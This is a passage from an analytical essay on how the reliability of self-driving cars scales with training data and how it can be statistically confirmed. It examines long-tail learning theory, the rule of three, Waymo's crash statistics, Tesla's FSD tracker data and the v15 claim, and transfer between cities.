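The network can learn the situation reliably only if this ratio is at least about 1, which means T must be at least about 1/(dp²). With d = 1,000, a situation that makes up one in a million examples first appears after about a million examples but takes about a billion to learn. A situation ten times as rare takes 100 times as many. Noise is the larger obstacle only when p is below 1/d, which is one in a thousand here. For more common situations, learning time depends mainly on how long they take to appear.

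Together with the Zipf distribution, this implies that the number of training examples needed grows as ε^(−2β/(β−1)). The exponent is twice what it would be for merely encountering the rare cases.

| | β = 2 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Data to encounter the cases that halve the error | 4 times | 32 times |
| Data to learn them despite the noise | 16 times | 1,024 times |
| Data to encounter the cases for one nine | 100 times | 100,000 times |
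| Data to learn them despite the noise | 10,000 times | 10 billion times |
| Exponent a, encountering only | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Exponent a, with noise | 0.25 | 0.1 |

If the bottom row applied to self-driving cars, imitation of ordinary driving would be a hopeless way to gain several nines.

### How well the argument applies to real networks

The derivation covers a network with a single hidden layer and plain gradient descent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deep networks do even worse because noise builds up from layer to layer. But depth could also help, since deep networks can apply what they learn in one situation to others. The artificial problem prevents this by giving each rare situation an arbitrary answer unrelated to the others. The random walk is also a simplification, because if random pushes moved the network far enough to spoil its predictions in common scenes, later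 examples of those scenes would tend to push it back.

Their main empirical support comes from Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022 while studying how to divide compute between model size and data. They put its data exponent below 0.1, close to what their formula gives for β = 1.25. Those values match an older fit that OpenAI published in 2020, with an exponent of 0.095 and no floor on the loss. DeepMind's published fit for Chinchilla has a data exponent of 0.28 and a loss that falls towards a floor. With that exponent, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 12 times the data, compared with 1,024 times for an exponent of 0.1. In their formula, 0.28 corresponds to a β of about 2.3, so language models support the mild version of the argument much better than the severe one.

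*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found an exponent of 0.188, without a floor, for the error in a car's predicted path. That would correspond to a β of about 1.6, although path error is a poor stand-in for failures.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. According to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail*, the company published their argument alongside two new products for finding and generating rare scenes. Their numbers are therefore worth checking, but researchers with no stake in those products have reached a related conclusion.

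Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that learning is difficult because dangerous events are extremely rare and each involves many variables, such as weather, road layout and other people's behaviour. The exact shape of the tail is not essential to their argument. They consider a problem in which ordinary events contribute nothing, on average, to the direction in which the network should change. If dangerous events have probability p, the estimate of that direction has at least 1/p times as much variance when developers train on all the data as when they discard the ordinary events. For one-in-a-million events, that is at least a million times as much. The result assumes that how much an example would change the network doesn't depend on whether the event is dangerous, which Liu and Feng expect to be roughly true at the start of training.

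They also point out that the problem gets worse as a car improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from. They write that in perception tasks, ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one. Existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one.

### Ways around the long tail

Developers can search a fleet's recordings for rare scenes and add them to the training data, so that these situations are more common there than on the road. Engineers call this mining. By the formula for the signal-to-noise ratio, making a situation 100 times as common reduces the number of training examples needed to learn it by a factor of 10,000. The fleet still has to encounter the situation, so at best mining removes only the extra data needed to overcome noise. Each halving of the error then takes 4 or 32 times as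 much data, instead of 16 or 1,024 times.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with 2 million short recordings of human driving, sorted into 23 types of situation. They picked two types that their network handled badly and added examples of each while keeping the total number of recordings constant. For one type of lane change, going from 4,972 examples to 21,836 cut the path error by 33%. For joining a highway from a side road, going from 643 to 2,569 cut it by 23%. Based on their general exponent of 0.188, achieving the same 33% cut by adding data of every kind would take about eight times as much data, or nearly 15 million extra recordings, compared with about 17,000 extra examples of the lane change. The comparison is rough, because the general exponent describes the average over all situations and may not hold for this lane change.

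The same researchers found that a network can learn to handle some rare situations without examples of them. They removed two types of situation from the training data, including steering around an obstacle at highway speed. A network trained on 50,000 recordings of the other types did worse in the missing situations than in similar ones. With 2 million recordings, the gap narrowed sharply, and the network steered around highway obstacles better than it handled some situations it had trained on. It seems to have combined what it had learned from highway driving and from avoiding obstacles at low speed. Koopman's example leaves out this kind of generalisation, but the two missing types combined familiar elements, and a true surprise may not. The results are also open-loop. In the team's simulator, safety scores improved quickly at first and more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings.

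*Driving The Long Tail* (2026), by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, describes how Mobileye takes mining further. Their example is a motorcyclist who has fallen in the road. This situation is so rare that a car can fail in it every time and still have a good average, so normal training does little to correct the failure. They propose to train on whichever named scenario currently has the worst average performance. An AI agent called Meteor examines the network's mistakes and guesses at a cause, such as not recognising pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes and checks whether the network fails in those too. If it finds too few, a generative model makes more. The paper reports no measurement of the effect on a car's failure rate.

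Near misses are another source of examples. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that near misses happen about 1,000 times as often as crashes in simulated testing. Training on both near misses and crashes improved safety by 90% at the university's test track. If that means 90% fewer crashes, the change in training data added one nine of reliability. But Henry Liu, who directs the track, describes a "seesaw problem", in which training that fixes one failure later brings back another side of the same problem or creates a new one.

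Reinforcement learning can remove the ambiguity in recorded driving, because a simulator can reward any acceptable action, not just the one a human happened to choose. This may partly explain why the reinforcement learners that Jeon and colleagues trained had far fewer collisions than their imitation networks. Mobileye itself has a decision-making system built on reinforcement learning with many simulated road users, according to Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*. The signal-to-noise argument therefore applies mainly to copying human drivers, and much less to learning in general. Rare dangers are still a problem, however, because a learner that seldom encounters them gets very noisy information about how to avoid them, as Liu and Feng point out.

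Developers can also pretrain a network on internet video before it learns to drive, which exposes it to rare events such as a flooded road without a test car having to find one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that broadly pretrained models improve the signal-to-noise ratio, but they consider the effect indirect. Liu and Feng are more hopeful because people learn to drive in under 100 hours, but they note that language and vision models still produce made-up content. Neither pair measures how much less driving data a pretrained network would need.

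A car can also get safely through a situation it has never learned to handle if it recognises that something is wrong and asks for help. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote human assistance "the unlikely hero" of the long tail, but warns that companies need to take its effectiveness more seriously. Assistance can raise M without improving the driving network, if the car notices the problem in time.

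### The rule of three

Even if developers solve the learning problem, they still have to show that the car has improved. If the true failure rate is λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is exp(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3 (ln 20 ≈ 2.996). A car with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore have less than a 5% chance of completing n miles without a failure, so a car that does so has a failure rate of at most 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and it means that a test without failures has to cover about three times the M it is meant to show.

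One failure during the test raises the car's requirement to 4.7 times the target M, and two failures raise it to 6.3 times M.

Kalra and Paddock applied the calculation to road deaths in their 2016 study for RAND. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, or one per 92 million. Self-driving cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

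Kalra and Paddock also considered harder and easier versions of the task. The last row of the table is for a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
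| A rate below that of human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The size of the improvement matters as much as the rarity of the failure. Proving that self-driving cars cause 5% fewer deaths than human drivers would take 215 billion miles of driving, while proving that they cause half as many would take about 1.8 billion.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has now driven nearly the 275 million miles in RAND's best-known estimate. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. They drove 50 million of those miles after March, and at that pace another 275 million would take about 16 months. The US death rate has risen slightly since RAND's study, to 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024, according to *Building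 Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. That reduces the required distance to 250 million miles.

But Waymo's miles don't meet the condition of no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, from a Tucson news site. This death counts even if the Waymo car was not at fault, because the human death rate also includes drivers who were not at fault. The crash reports behind that article cover only June 2025 to May 2026, so they don't give the total number of deaths for all of Waymo's miles. Even a single death in 271.3 million miles would put the upper bound at about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, above the national rate, and any further deaths would raise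 it. Waymo's miles also come from many software versions and from city streets, while the national rate covers every kind of road. Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to measure less extreme failures. According to Waymo, human drivers in the areas where it operates have about 0.23 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. At that rate, they would have about 50 such crashes over the 220.6 million miles Waymo's cars had driven by March 2026. Waymo's cars had about three. Even if that was lucky and nine would be more typical, their rate would still be more than 80% below that of human drivers. The comparison is Waymo's and depends on how well it matches human driving to the same streets, but the difference is too large to be chance.

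### Each improvement takes longer to confirm

Confirming a target of M miles requires driving three times that distance, so doubling M doubles the miles needed, and each additional nine of reliability multiplies them by ten. A fleet of fixed size therefore takes twice as long to confirm each doubling as the one before.

The test also has to start again whenever the software changes in a way that could affect safety. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars drives 22 million miles a year. With a new version every three months, each version gets about 5.5 million miles, enough to show an M of 1.8 million at most. A company that drives 50 million miles a quarter, as Waymo does, can show an M of about 17 million per version. That is enough to test for serious injuries, which human drivers cause or suffer about once every 4 million miles, but far too little to test for deaths. To confirm a higher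 M, a company must expand its fleet, release new versions less often, or assume that some of the evidence from old versions still applies.

Detecting an improvement takes more driving than setting a lower limit. Suppose the old version's M is known and the new version may have doubled it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at 95% confidence, the new version has to drive about 19 times the old M. Over that distance, an unimproved car would have about 19 failures and an improved one about ten. If the old M is 1,950 miles, the test takes about 38,000 miles, which a few dozen cars can drive in a week. If the old M is a million miles, the test takes about 19 million.

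Understanding Robots points out that new companies face a further difficulty, because regulators want to know that a car is safe before they allow it on the roads in large numbers, but only large-scale driving can provide the data. Private test tracks are too orderly, and results with a safety driver may not carry over to driving without one. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot programmes that expand step by step, with regulations that change as evidence comes in.

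### Accelerated testing

A simulator can make dangerous events happen more often. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every million miles, and a self-driving car crashes in one in ten of these cases. On the road, the car has one such crash every 10 million miles. If a simulator makes the dangerous manoeuvre 1,000 times as common, the car crashes once every 10,000 simulated miles. In this method, called importance sampling, testers then count each simulated crash as a thousandth of a real one to recover the correct rate.

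Deciding which manoeuvres to make more common is the difficult part. Most crashes involve a sequence of actions by several road users, and Liu and Feng report that earlier versions of importance sampling became very inefficient for such complex scenes. In 2023, Feng, Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train virtual cars to challenge the car under test. Their training method keeps only safety-critical moments, which greatly reduces the noise in learning. A real car responded to these virtual cars on test tracks that imitated city and highway driving. The method made testing thousands of times as fast, according to University of Michigan Engineering (2023).

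According to the university's 2026 account of the work, the saving is 99.9% of the test miles. That would reduce RAND's figures from 275 million miles to 275,000, and from 11 billion to 11 million. The same amount of testing could then confirm three more nines of reliability, and a 275,000-mile test is short enough to repeat for every release.

The result is only as accurate as the simulator's assumptions. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as the testers assume, the car's true crash rate from them is twice the estimate. Liu and Feng warn that even small errors in how simulated people behave can make a car look much safer or more dangerous than it is. A simulator also can't reveal failures caused by things nobody built into it, such as a kind of obstacle its designers never imagined. Showing that such failures occur no more than once every 10 million miles still takes about 30 million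 miles on real roads, however many miles the car has driven in simulation.

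## How fast self-driving cars have improved

Waymo's reports to California give the longest early record of how M, the distance between failures, grew on public roads. Failures here are disengagements by its test drivers. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* covers 2015 and 2016, a later Waymo post covers 2017 and 2018, and VentureBeat reported the figures for 2019.

| Year | Miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Doubling time at that year's pace |
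|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,000 | 341 | 1,250 | |
| 2016 | 636,000 | 124 | 5,000 | 6 months |
| 2017 | 352,000 | about 63 | 5,595 | 6 years |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 | 1 year |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | about 110 | 13,219 | 4 years |

From 2015 to 2018, M rose almost ninefold, doubling about once a year on average, but only one of the three yearly increases was close to that pace. M roughly quadrupled between the first two reports and hardly improved between the second and third, so extrapolating from either pair would have given a poor forecast. Including 2019 lengthens the average doubling time to 14 months.

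Some of this unevenness is chance. With only about 63 disengagements in 2017, the change from 2016 could have been anything from a fall of a fifth to a rise of nearly half. Waymo also drove less in California in 2017 than in any other year in the table. Between 2015 and 2019, its cumulative miles in the state and its M both grew about tenfold. In the formula M = kE^a, that gives an exponent a of about 1, which agrees with Merkel's estimate from the earlier part of the same data. Testing outside California probably makes both estimates too high. By the end of 2018, Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles across the country and 7 billion in simulation, where its engineers could turn one disengagement into hundreds or thousands of similar scenes.

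### Why the counts are hard to compare

Cruise seemed to improve faster than Waymo. Its miles per disengagement rose from about 1,250 in 2017 to 5,205 in 2018 and 12,200 in 2019, doubling about every seven months. Within 2019, the figure rose from 7,635 in the first half to 20,110 in the second. But according to VentureBeat, Cruise attributed that jump to both upgrades and revamped testing procedures, and Cruise's figures don't separate the two.

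The reports of other companies show how little such comparisons can mean.

| Company | Miles per disengagement, 2018 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1.1 | 118 | 100-fold |
| Baidu | 205 | 18,050 | 88-fold |
| Pony.ai | 1,022 | 6,476 | 6.3-fold |
| Cruise | 5,205 | 12,221 | 2.3-fold |
| Nuro | 1,028 | 2,022 | 2-fold |
| Waymo | 11,017 | 13,219 | 1.2-fold |
| Aurora | 87 | 94 | 1.1-fold |
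| Zoox | 1,922 | 1,596 | 0.8-fold |

By these figures, Baidu overtook Waymo within a year, with four cars. Baidu's 2019 figure is based on six disengagements in 108,300 miles, which is compatible with an M anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles. Apple's hundredfold gain came in a year when it cut its driving from nearly 80,000 miles to 7,500, so it may have changed where or how it tested.

Aurora may have improved more than its almost flat figure suggests. In a typical mile in 2019, its cars encountered about three times as many other cars and nearly ten times as many pedestrians as in 2018. Its drivers also took over before situations the software had not yet learned to handle. Aurora counted these "policy" disengagements separately from those in which the driver feared an accident. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, asked whether 100 million miles in a flat, dry and empty area were comparable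 to 100 miles in Pittsburgh.

The rules also left companies room for judgement. Waymo wrote that it set a low threshold for counting a disengagement because each one was useful for training, and that it looked for difficult places to drive. A company that did the opposite could report a much higher M with the same software. Critics told VentureBeat that companies could leave out some failures, such as a car running a red light to avoid pedestrians. No one can extend the table to the present on the same basis, because California has since abandoned disengagement reports.

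### Tesla's record from volunteers

Tesla doesn't publish its disengagement data, so the best public evidence is the FSD Community Tracker. Roth took the release with the most data in each major version and added a figure for all of version 14 as of June 2026.

| Version | Miles per critical disengagement | Change | Date in Roth's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 | | Start of 2022 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 | 1.6-fold | Mid-2022 |
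| 12.6.4 | 209 | None | Mid-2023 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 | 1.9-fold | Mid-2024 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 | 2.7-fold | Late 2025 |
| All of version 14 | 1,950 | 1.9-fold | Early 2026 |

Roth's dates are not release dates, and at least two are much too early. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving data makes Elon Musk lower expectations* (2024) reported that version 12.5 was only starting to reach customers in early August 2024, so version 12.6.4 must have come out more than a year after Roth's date for it. Version 13.2 was the latest release in January 2025, according to Fortune, and version 14 arrived in October 2025.

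Correcting the dates makes the flat stretch longer and the later rise steeper. M rose from 128 at the start of 2022 to 273 for version 12.5 (all releases combined) in August 2024, doubling about every 28 months. It then rose to 1,950 in June 2026, doubling about every eight months. Roth's fit, which gives recent versions more weight, has M doubling every 0.97 years (about 12 months). METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, earlier estimated a doubling time of about 20 months.

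The tracker's monthly figures, which don't depend on release dates, show the same pattern. The share of logged drives with a critical disengagement fell from 38% in February 2022 to 5% in March 2023. It then rose as high as 18% in November 2023, and at 4% in October 2025 it was only slightly lower than two and a half years earlier. In December 2025, with version 14 in use, it was 0.8%, and in May 2026 it was 1.8%.

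The flat stretch coincides with the move from version 11 to version 12, when Tesla replaced much of its hand-written city driving software with a neural network. The old design was mature, and the new one had to relearn what the old one could do. Roth describes the same kind of disruption in version 14.3.2 and notes that the software eventually performed much better after the earlier rewrite than before it. If the rewrite explains the flat stretch, progress stalled partly because Tesla was doing work that led to later gains. The tracker can't confirm this because it doesn't show how much version 11 would have improved with two more years of work.

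Version 14 is a large improvement over version 13, but how large is uncertain. Roth calls it five- to eightfold. The figures in Roth's charts show about a fourfold improvement, from 444 miles for all of version 13.2 to between 1,640 and 1,750 for versions 14.2 and 14.3. Because the interval for version 13.2 runs from 218 to 670 miles, the improvement could be anywhere from about 2.6-fold to eightfold. The figure for version 14 as a whole, 1,950 miles, is higher than the figure for either 14.2 or 14.3, probably because the early drives on version 14.1 raised it. The last step in the table, from 1,051 to 1,950, is therefore not a measured improvement between one release and the next.

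### The version 14.1 peak

Those early drives on version 14.1 averaged 9,263 miles per critical disengagement, and 4,109 in cities alone. Wall Street Pit's *Tesla Nears Breakthrough* reported that the investment bank Piper Sandler took the rise from 441 miles to more than 9,200 as a sign that Tesla was "very close" to driving without supervision. The figure dropped to about 1,640 miles with version 14.2.

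Roth tested three explanations for the drop. One was that inexperienced drivers had joined, because Tesla released version 14.2 with a free 30-day trial to about 1.5 million cars. Excluding drivers with under 50 logged miles changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by no more than half a percentage point. Another was that the software had become worse. Only 17 drivers had usable figures for both versions 13 and 14. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by an average of 1.6 points, and 12 of them did as well or better on version 14. This comparison can't rule out a decline within version 14, because it combines all version 14 drives.

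The remaining explanation is the small number of early drives, which Roth considers the cause. When a version has few miles, a single critical disengagement can halve its M. Roth also argues that the share of drives without a critical disengagement "barely moves" across version 14, but this argument is weak. The share fell from 99.8% to 98.9%, so drives with a critical disengagement rose from 0.2% to 1.1% of the total, about the same fivefold change as in M.

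Chance probably doesn't explain the whole peak either. It is most plausible as an explanation if the figure came from a single critical disengagement in 9,263 miles. Even then, if the true M was 1,950, drivers would have had almost five on average over that distance, and one or none only about 5% of the time. The early users may therefore have driven on easier roads or been slower to take over. Roth's filter wouldn't reveal this, because it only separates heavy users from light ones.

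Smaller errors of the same kind had happened before. When Electrek looked at version 12.5, drivers had logged 1,591 miles and the tracker showed 331 miles per critical disengagement, up from 181 for version 12.3.6. That rate was based on only about five disengagements, which is compatible with any M from 140 to 980 miles. With more data, the figure for version 12.5 settled at 273 miles.

### Biases in the tracker

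Roth found data for 387 volunteers, who were mostly keen and experienced users in North America rather than a random sample of Tesla drivers. By August 2024 the volunteers had logged about 150,000 miles, while Tesla claimed to have 1.6 billion miles of data. Roth also found that 76% of individual drivers' records on version 14 contained no critical disengagement, so the headline figure depends on the minority of drivers who had one.

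The tracker's results also depend on where the volunteers live. Roth's figures are 2,524 miles per critical disengagement for Texas, 345 for California and 80 for Oregon. Nevada's volunteers had recorded no critical disengagements, which puts the state's figure above 21,000 miles. If more Texans joined and some Californians left, the tracker would show an improvement even if the software stayed the same. It would also show one if drivers came to trust the car and took over later than they used to.

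The rate of progress also depends on which disengagements we count. Between versions 12.3 and 14.3, the share of drives with a critical disengagement fell from 7.8% to 1.0%. The share with any disengagement fell from 43% to 17% by version 14.2, then rose to 35% in version 14.3. A passenger might think the car became much worse between 14.2 and 14.3, even though critical disengagements stayed as rare as before.

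Critical disengagements are far more common than major crashes. Roth divides Tesla's figure of 5.3 million miles per major crash under supervision by 1,950 miles per critical disengagement and gets about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash. But those crashes happened despite a human who was ready to intervene, so we can't tell from the ratio how many of the 2,700 cases would have ended in a crash if nobody had been supervising.

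### The claim for version 15

Tesla began sending version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software to a first group of customers on 21 November 2026. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla writes that a new vision encoder, the part of the network that interprets camera images, improved "the critical intervention rate by 25x". Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos.

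A 25-fold gain is more than four and a half doublings, which would take four to five years at the tracker's average pace, but Tesla would have made it about 13 months after version 14. This is possible because a new design can raise M in one step, and pretraining on video could plausibly prepare a car for rare situations. However, Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla has not disclosed how far the previous version drove between critical interventions or under what conditions.

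*Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports Electrek's estimate that the claim would put version 15 at roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions. That is close to 25 times the 1,950 miles in the volunteer tracker, the best public baseline, so Electrek appears to have multiplied the baseline by 25. If so, the estimate adds no evidence that the claim is true. The calculation also isn't valid if Tesla counts critical interventions differently from the volunteers.

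Tesla's baseline may include takeovers that were not critical. In version 14, a menu appeared after each takeover and stayed on the screen until the driver gave a reason. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that many owners were so annoyed that they chose "Critical" every time. Version 15 no longer has the menu. If Tesla counted those answers, and four in five of them were not critical, a 25-fold fall in the count would correspond to only a fivefold improvement. Tesla may well have used a different measure, such as replaying recorded scenes or having its own staff judge each takeover.

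An earlier claim of this kind was too optimistic. In 2024 Musk said version 12.4 would drive five to ten times as far between interventions. Tesla never released it widely, and by August he was talking about doubling the distance with version 12.5. In the tracker's eventual figures, the distance rose from 181 miles for version 12.3.6 to 273 for version 12.5, a 1.5-fold gain.

By the rule of three, drivers would need to go about 150,000 miles on version 15 without a critical disengagement to show that M is at least 50,000. The tracker had collected about that many miles across all versions by August 2024. Showing that version 15 is better than version 14 would take only about 5,800 miles without a critical disengagement. But the first reports will come mainly from early users, as they did for version 14.1, so even a very high first figure would be weak evidence until the December release reaches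 ordinary customers.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers

Driverless cars have no takeovers to count, so crashes become the main measure. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of street in the same cities, counting crashes regardless of fault. Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. In terms of M, that is 1.5 million miles per injury crash for Waymo and 265,000 for human drivers.

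The table below shows how the comparison has changed. The first row comes from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the second from EVMagz, and the rest from Waymo.

| Data up to | Driverless miles | Serious injury or death | Airbag deployed | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 57 million | 85% fewer | | |
| June 2025 | 96 million | 91% fewer | 79% fewer | |
| December 2025 | 171 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
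| March 2026 | 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

In the year to June 2026, Waymo's total mileage almost tripled, a doubling time of about eight months. Its safety advantage over human drivers hardly changed, except in the most serious crashes, where the counts are very small.

Each row includes all the miles before it, so a recent improvement would show up only slowly. Waymo doesn't publish results by year or by software version. It argues that smaller groups of miles would give less reliable statistics, and that recent miles already make up most of the total. But an earlier edition of Waymo's figures is still available, so we can subtract its totals from the newer ones to isolate the miles added since. We calculated the counts below from Waymo's published percentages. The second column includes some of Atlanta's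 miles from 2025, because Waymo added that city to the totals only in 2026.

| | Up to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 171 million | 101 million |
| Crashes with any injury | 122 (0.71 per million miles) | 61 (0.61 per million miles) |
| Crashes with an airbag deployed | 48 (0.28 per million miles) | 32 (0.32 per million miles) |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 3 | 0 |

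The injury rate fell by about 15% and the airbag rate rose by about 13%, but chance could easily account for both changes. Half of the miles in the first column were driven before about May 2025, so the two columns are roughly a year apart. The injury figures imply that M was doubling about every four years. They are consistent with no improvement or with a doubling time as short as 16 months, but not with one close to the eight months in which mileage doubled. If the injury rate had halved, Waymo would have had about 36 injury crashes in the first half of 2026.

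Waymo's cars had no recorded serious-injury crashes in 2026, while human drivers would have had about 20 over the same distance. Even at Waymo's earlier rate, its cars would have had fewer than two on average, and the chance of having none was about one in six. The count may still rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it has the report.

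Waymo's cars may have stopped improving much on this measure because other drivers now cause a large share of the remaining crashes. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars have had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, which now make up almost half of the total. *Rise of the machines*, a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. A better driving network can avoid braking suddenly, but it can't stop an inattentive driver from running into the back of the car. Such crashes act like the floor in a scaling law, so M for the failures that Waymo causes could still be doubling quickly while M for all injury crashes barely moves.

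### An independent check

The IIHS study is valuable because its researchers picked out the crashes serious enough for a human driver to have reported them to the police. They reviewed 736 incidents involving automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged that only 22% were that serious, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. Of these, 89 involved Waymo, 50 involved Cruise and ten involved Zoox. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had supplied its mileage.

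Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The 68% reduction is smaller than the 82% that Waymo reports for injury crashes, but the IIHS also included crashes without injuries. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS found a reduction of 81%.

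The agreement makes it unlikely that Waymo's result comes from a favourable choice of crashes, although the mileage figures still came from Waymo. The study supports the company's claim that its cars are much safer than human drivers. Because it ends in 2024, it does not show whether the cars have improved since.

### Tesla's driverless cars

Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and human monitors. According to Understanding Robots, Tesla began operating a few cars there without monitors in January 2026 and had around 25 such cars by April. By autumn it had registered 578 Model Y robotaxis in Texas, some still with monitors, and 158 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals.

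On 2 December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Waymo needed ten years for its first 10 million and that Tesla did not make clear whether its total includes supervised trips. It probably includes many, since in July Tesla counted only 380,000 miles without supervision. Either way, the comparison reflects fleet size. Waymo spent its first ten years inventing the technology with a few test cars, and a company with enough cars on the road can reach 10 million miles quickly whatever its M.

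Tesla said it had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles without "notable" incidents (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If that means no crashes with injuries, human drivers in Austin would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance, based on Waymo's estimate of 3.25 per million miles. A fleet with that crash rate would have a 29% chance of having none. A fleet ten times as safe would probably have none either, so the result does little to show how Tesla's safety compares with that of human drivers.

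The earlier, supervised service had seven incidents in about 280,000 miles between June and October 2025, according to Wall Street Pit, or one every 40,000 miles. Companies must report even minor contact, so this rate is not comparable with the rate of crashes reported to the police. If the IIHS's share of 22% applied here, one or two of the seven would have counted as police-reported crashes. That would be about 5.5 per million miles, somewhat worse than the human rate of 4.06, but one or two crashes are too few for a reliable comparison, and the monitors may have prevented others.

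Understanding Robots concludes that there is no good data yet on the safety of Tesla's driverless cars, but it considers the rapid expansion a credible sign that Tesla trusts its technology. Expansion is weaker evidence of safety than a crash rate because a company under pressure to grow may accept more risk.

### From one city to the next

Waymo's launches provide some evidence about transfer, or how much skill learned in one place reduces the work needed in another. The project began at Google in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix 11 years later, in 2020. Paid driverless rides followed in San Francisco in 2023, in Los Angeles in 2024, and in Austin and Atlanta in 2025.

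The shrinking gaps between launches suggest that most of the work was common to all cities. But the gaps shrank partly because Waymo prepared for several cities at once. Its cars had been driving in California for years before the Phoenix launch, and VentureBeat reported in early 2020 that the company was already mapping Los Angeles. More money, more cars and more permissive regulators could also have shortened the later gaps, even if no skill transferred between cities.

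Crash rates are a better guide to whether the driving itself transferred.

| City | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 9 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |

On the streets where Waymo drives, human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo has 1.2 times as many. Waymo has driven much less in Austin and Atlanta than in the three cities where it started earlier. Its injury crash rate in Austin is slightly below the rates in those three cities, and its rate in Atlanta is within their range. The Atlanta rate is based on about seven crashes, so the true rate could be less than half the measured one or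 twice as high.

The IIHS results vary more by city. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin. The Austin sample was small and came from Waymo's earliest driverless miles there, so the result could reflect a period of local learning or just bad luck.

Waymo also opens a service only once it is satisfied with its own test results. Similar crash rates therefore mean that it could reach the same standard in each city, and that the later cities didn't need another 11 years, but moving to a new city may still take local work. Roth argues that Tesla can avoid even that, because its cars don't depend on detailed maps and each improvement applies everywhere at once. This seems only partly true, judging by the tracker's figures for individual states. The same software had an M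 about 30 times as high in Texas as in Oregon, although some of that gap may come from a few volunteers and their habits.

New kinds of road have been harder for Waymo than new cities. Its crash comparisons cover only surface streets because it had driven too few freeway miles for a separate result. In November 2026 it withdrew from freeways after its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, which they could not handle reliably despite years of safe city driving.

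## How training effort grows with task difficulty

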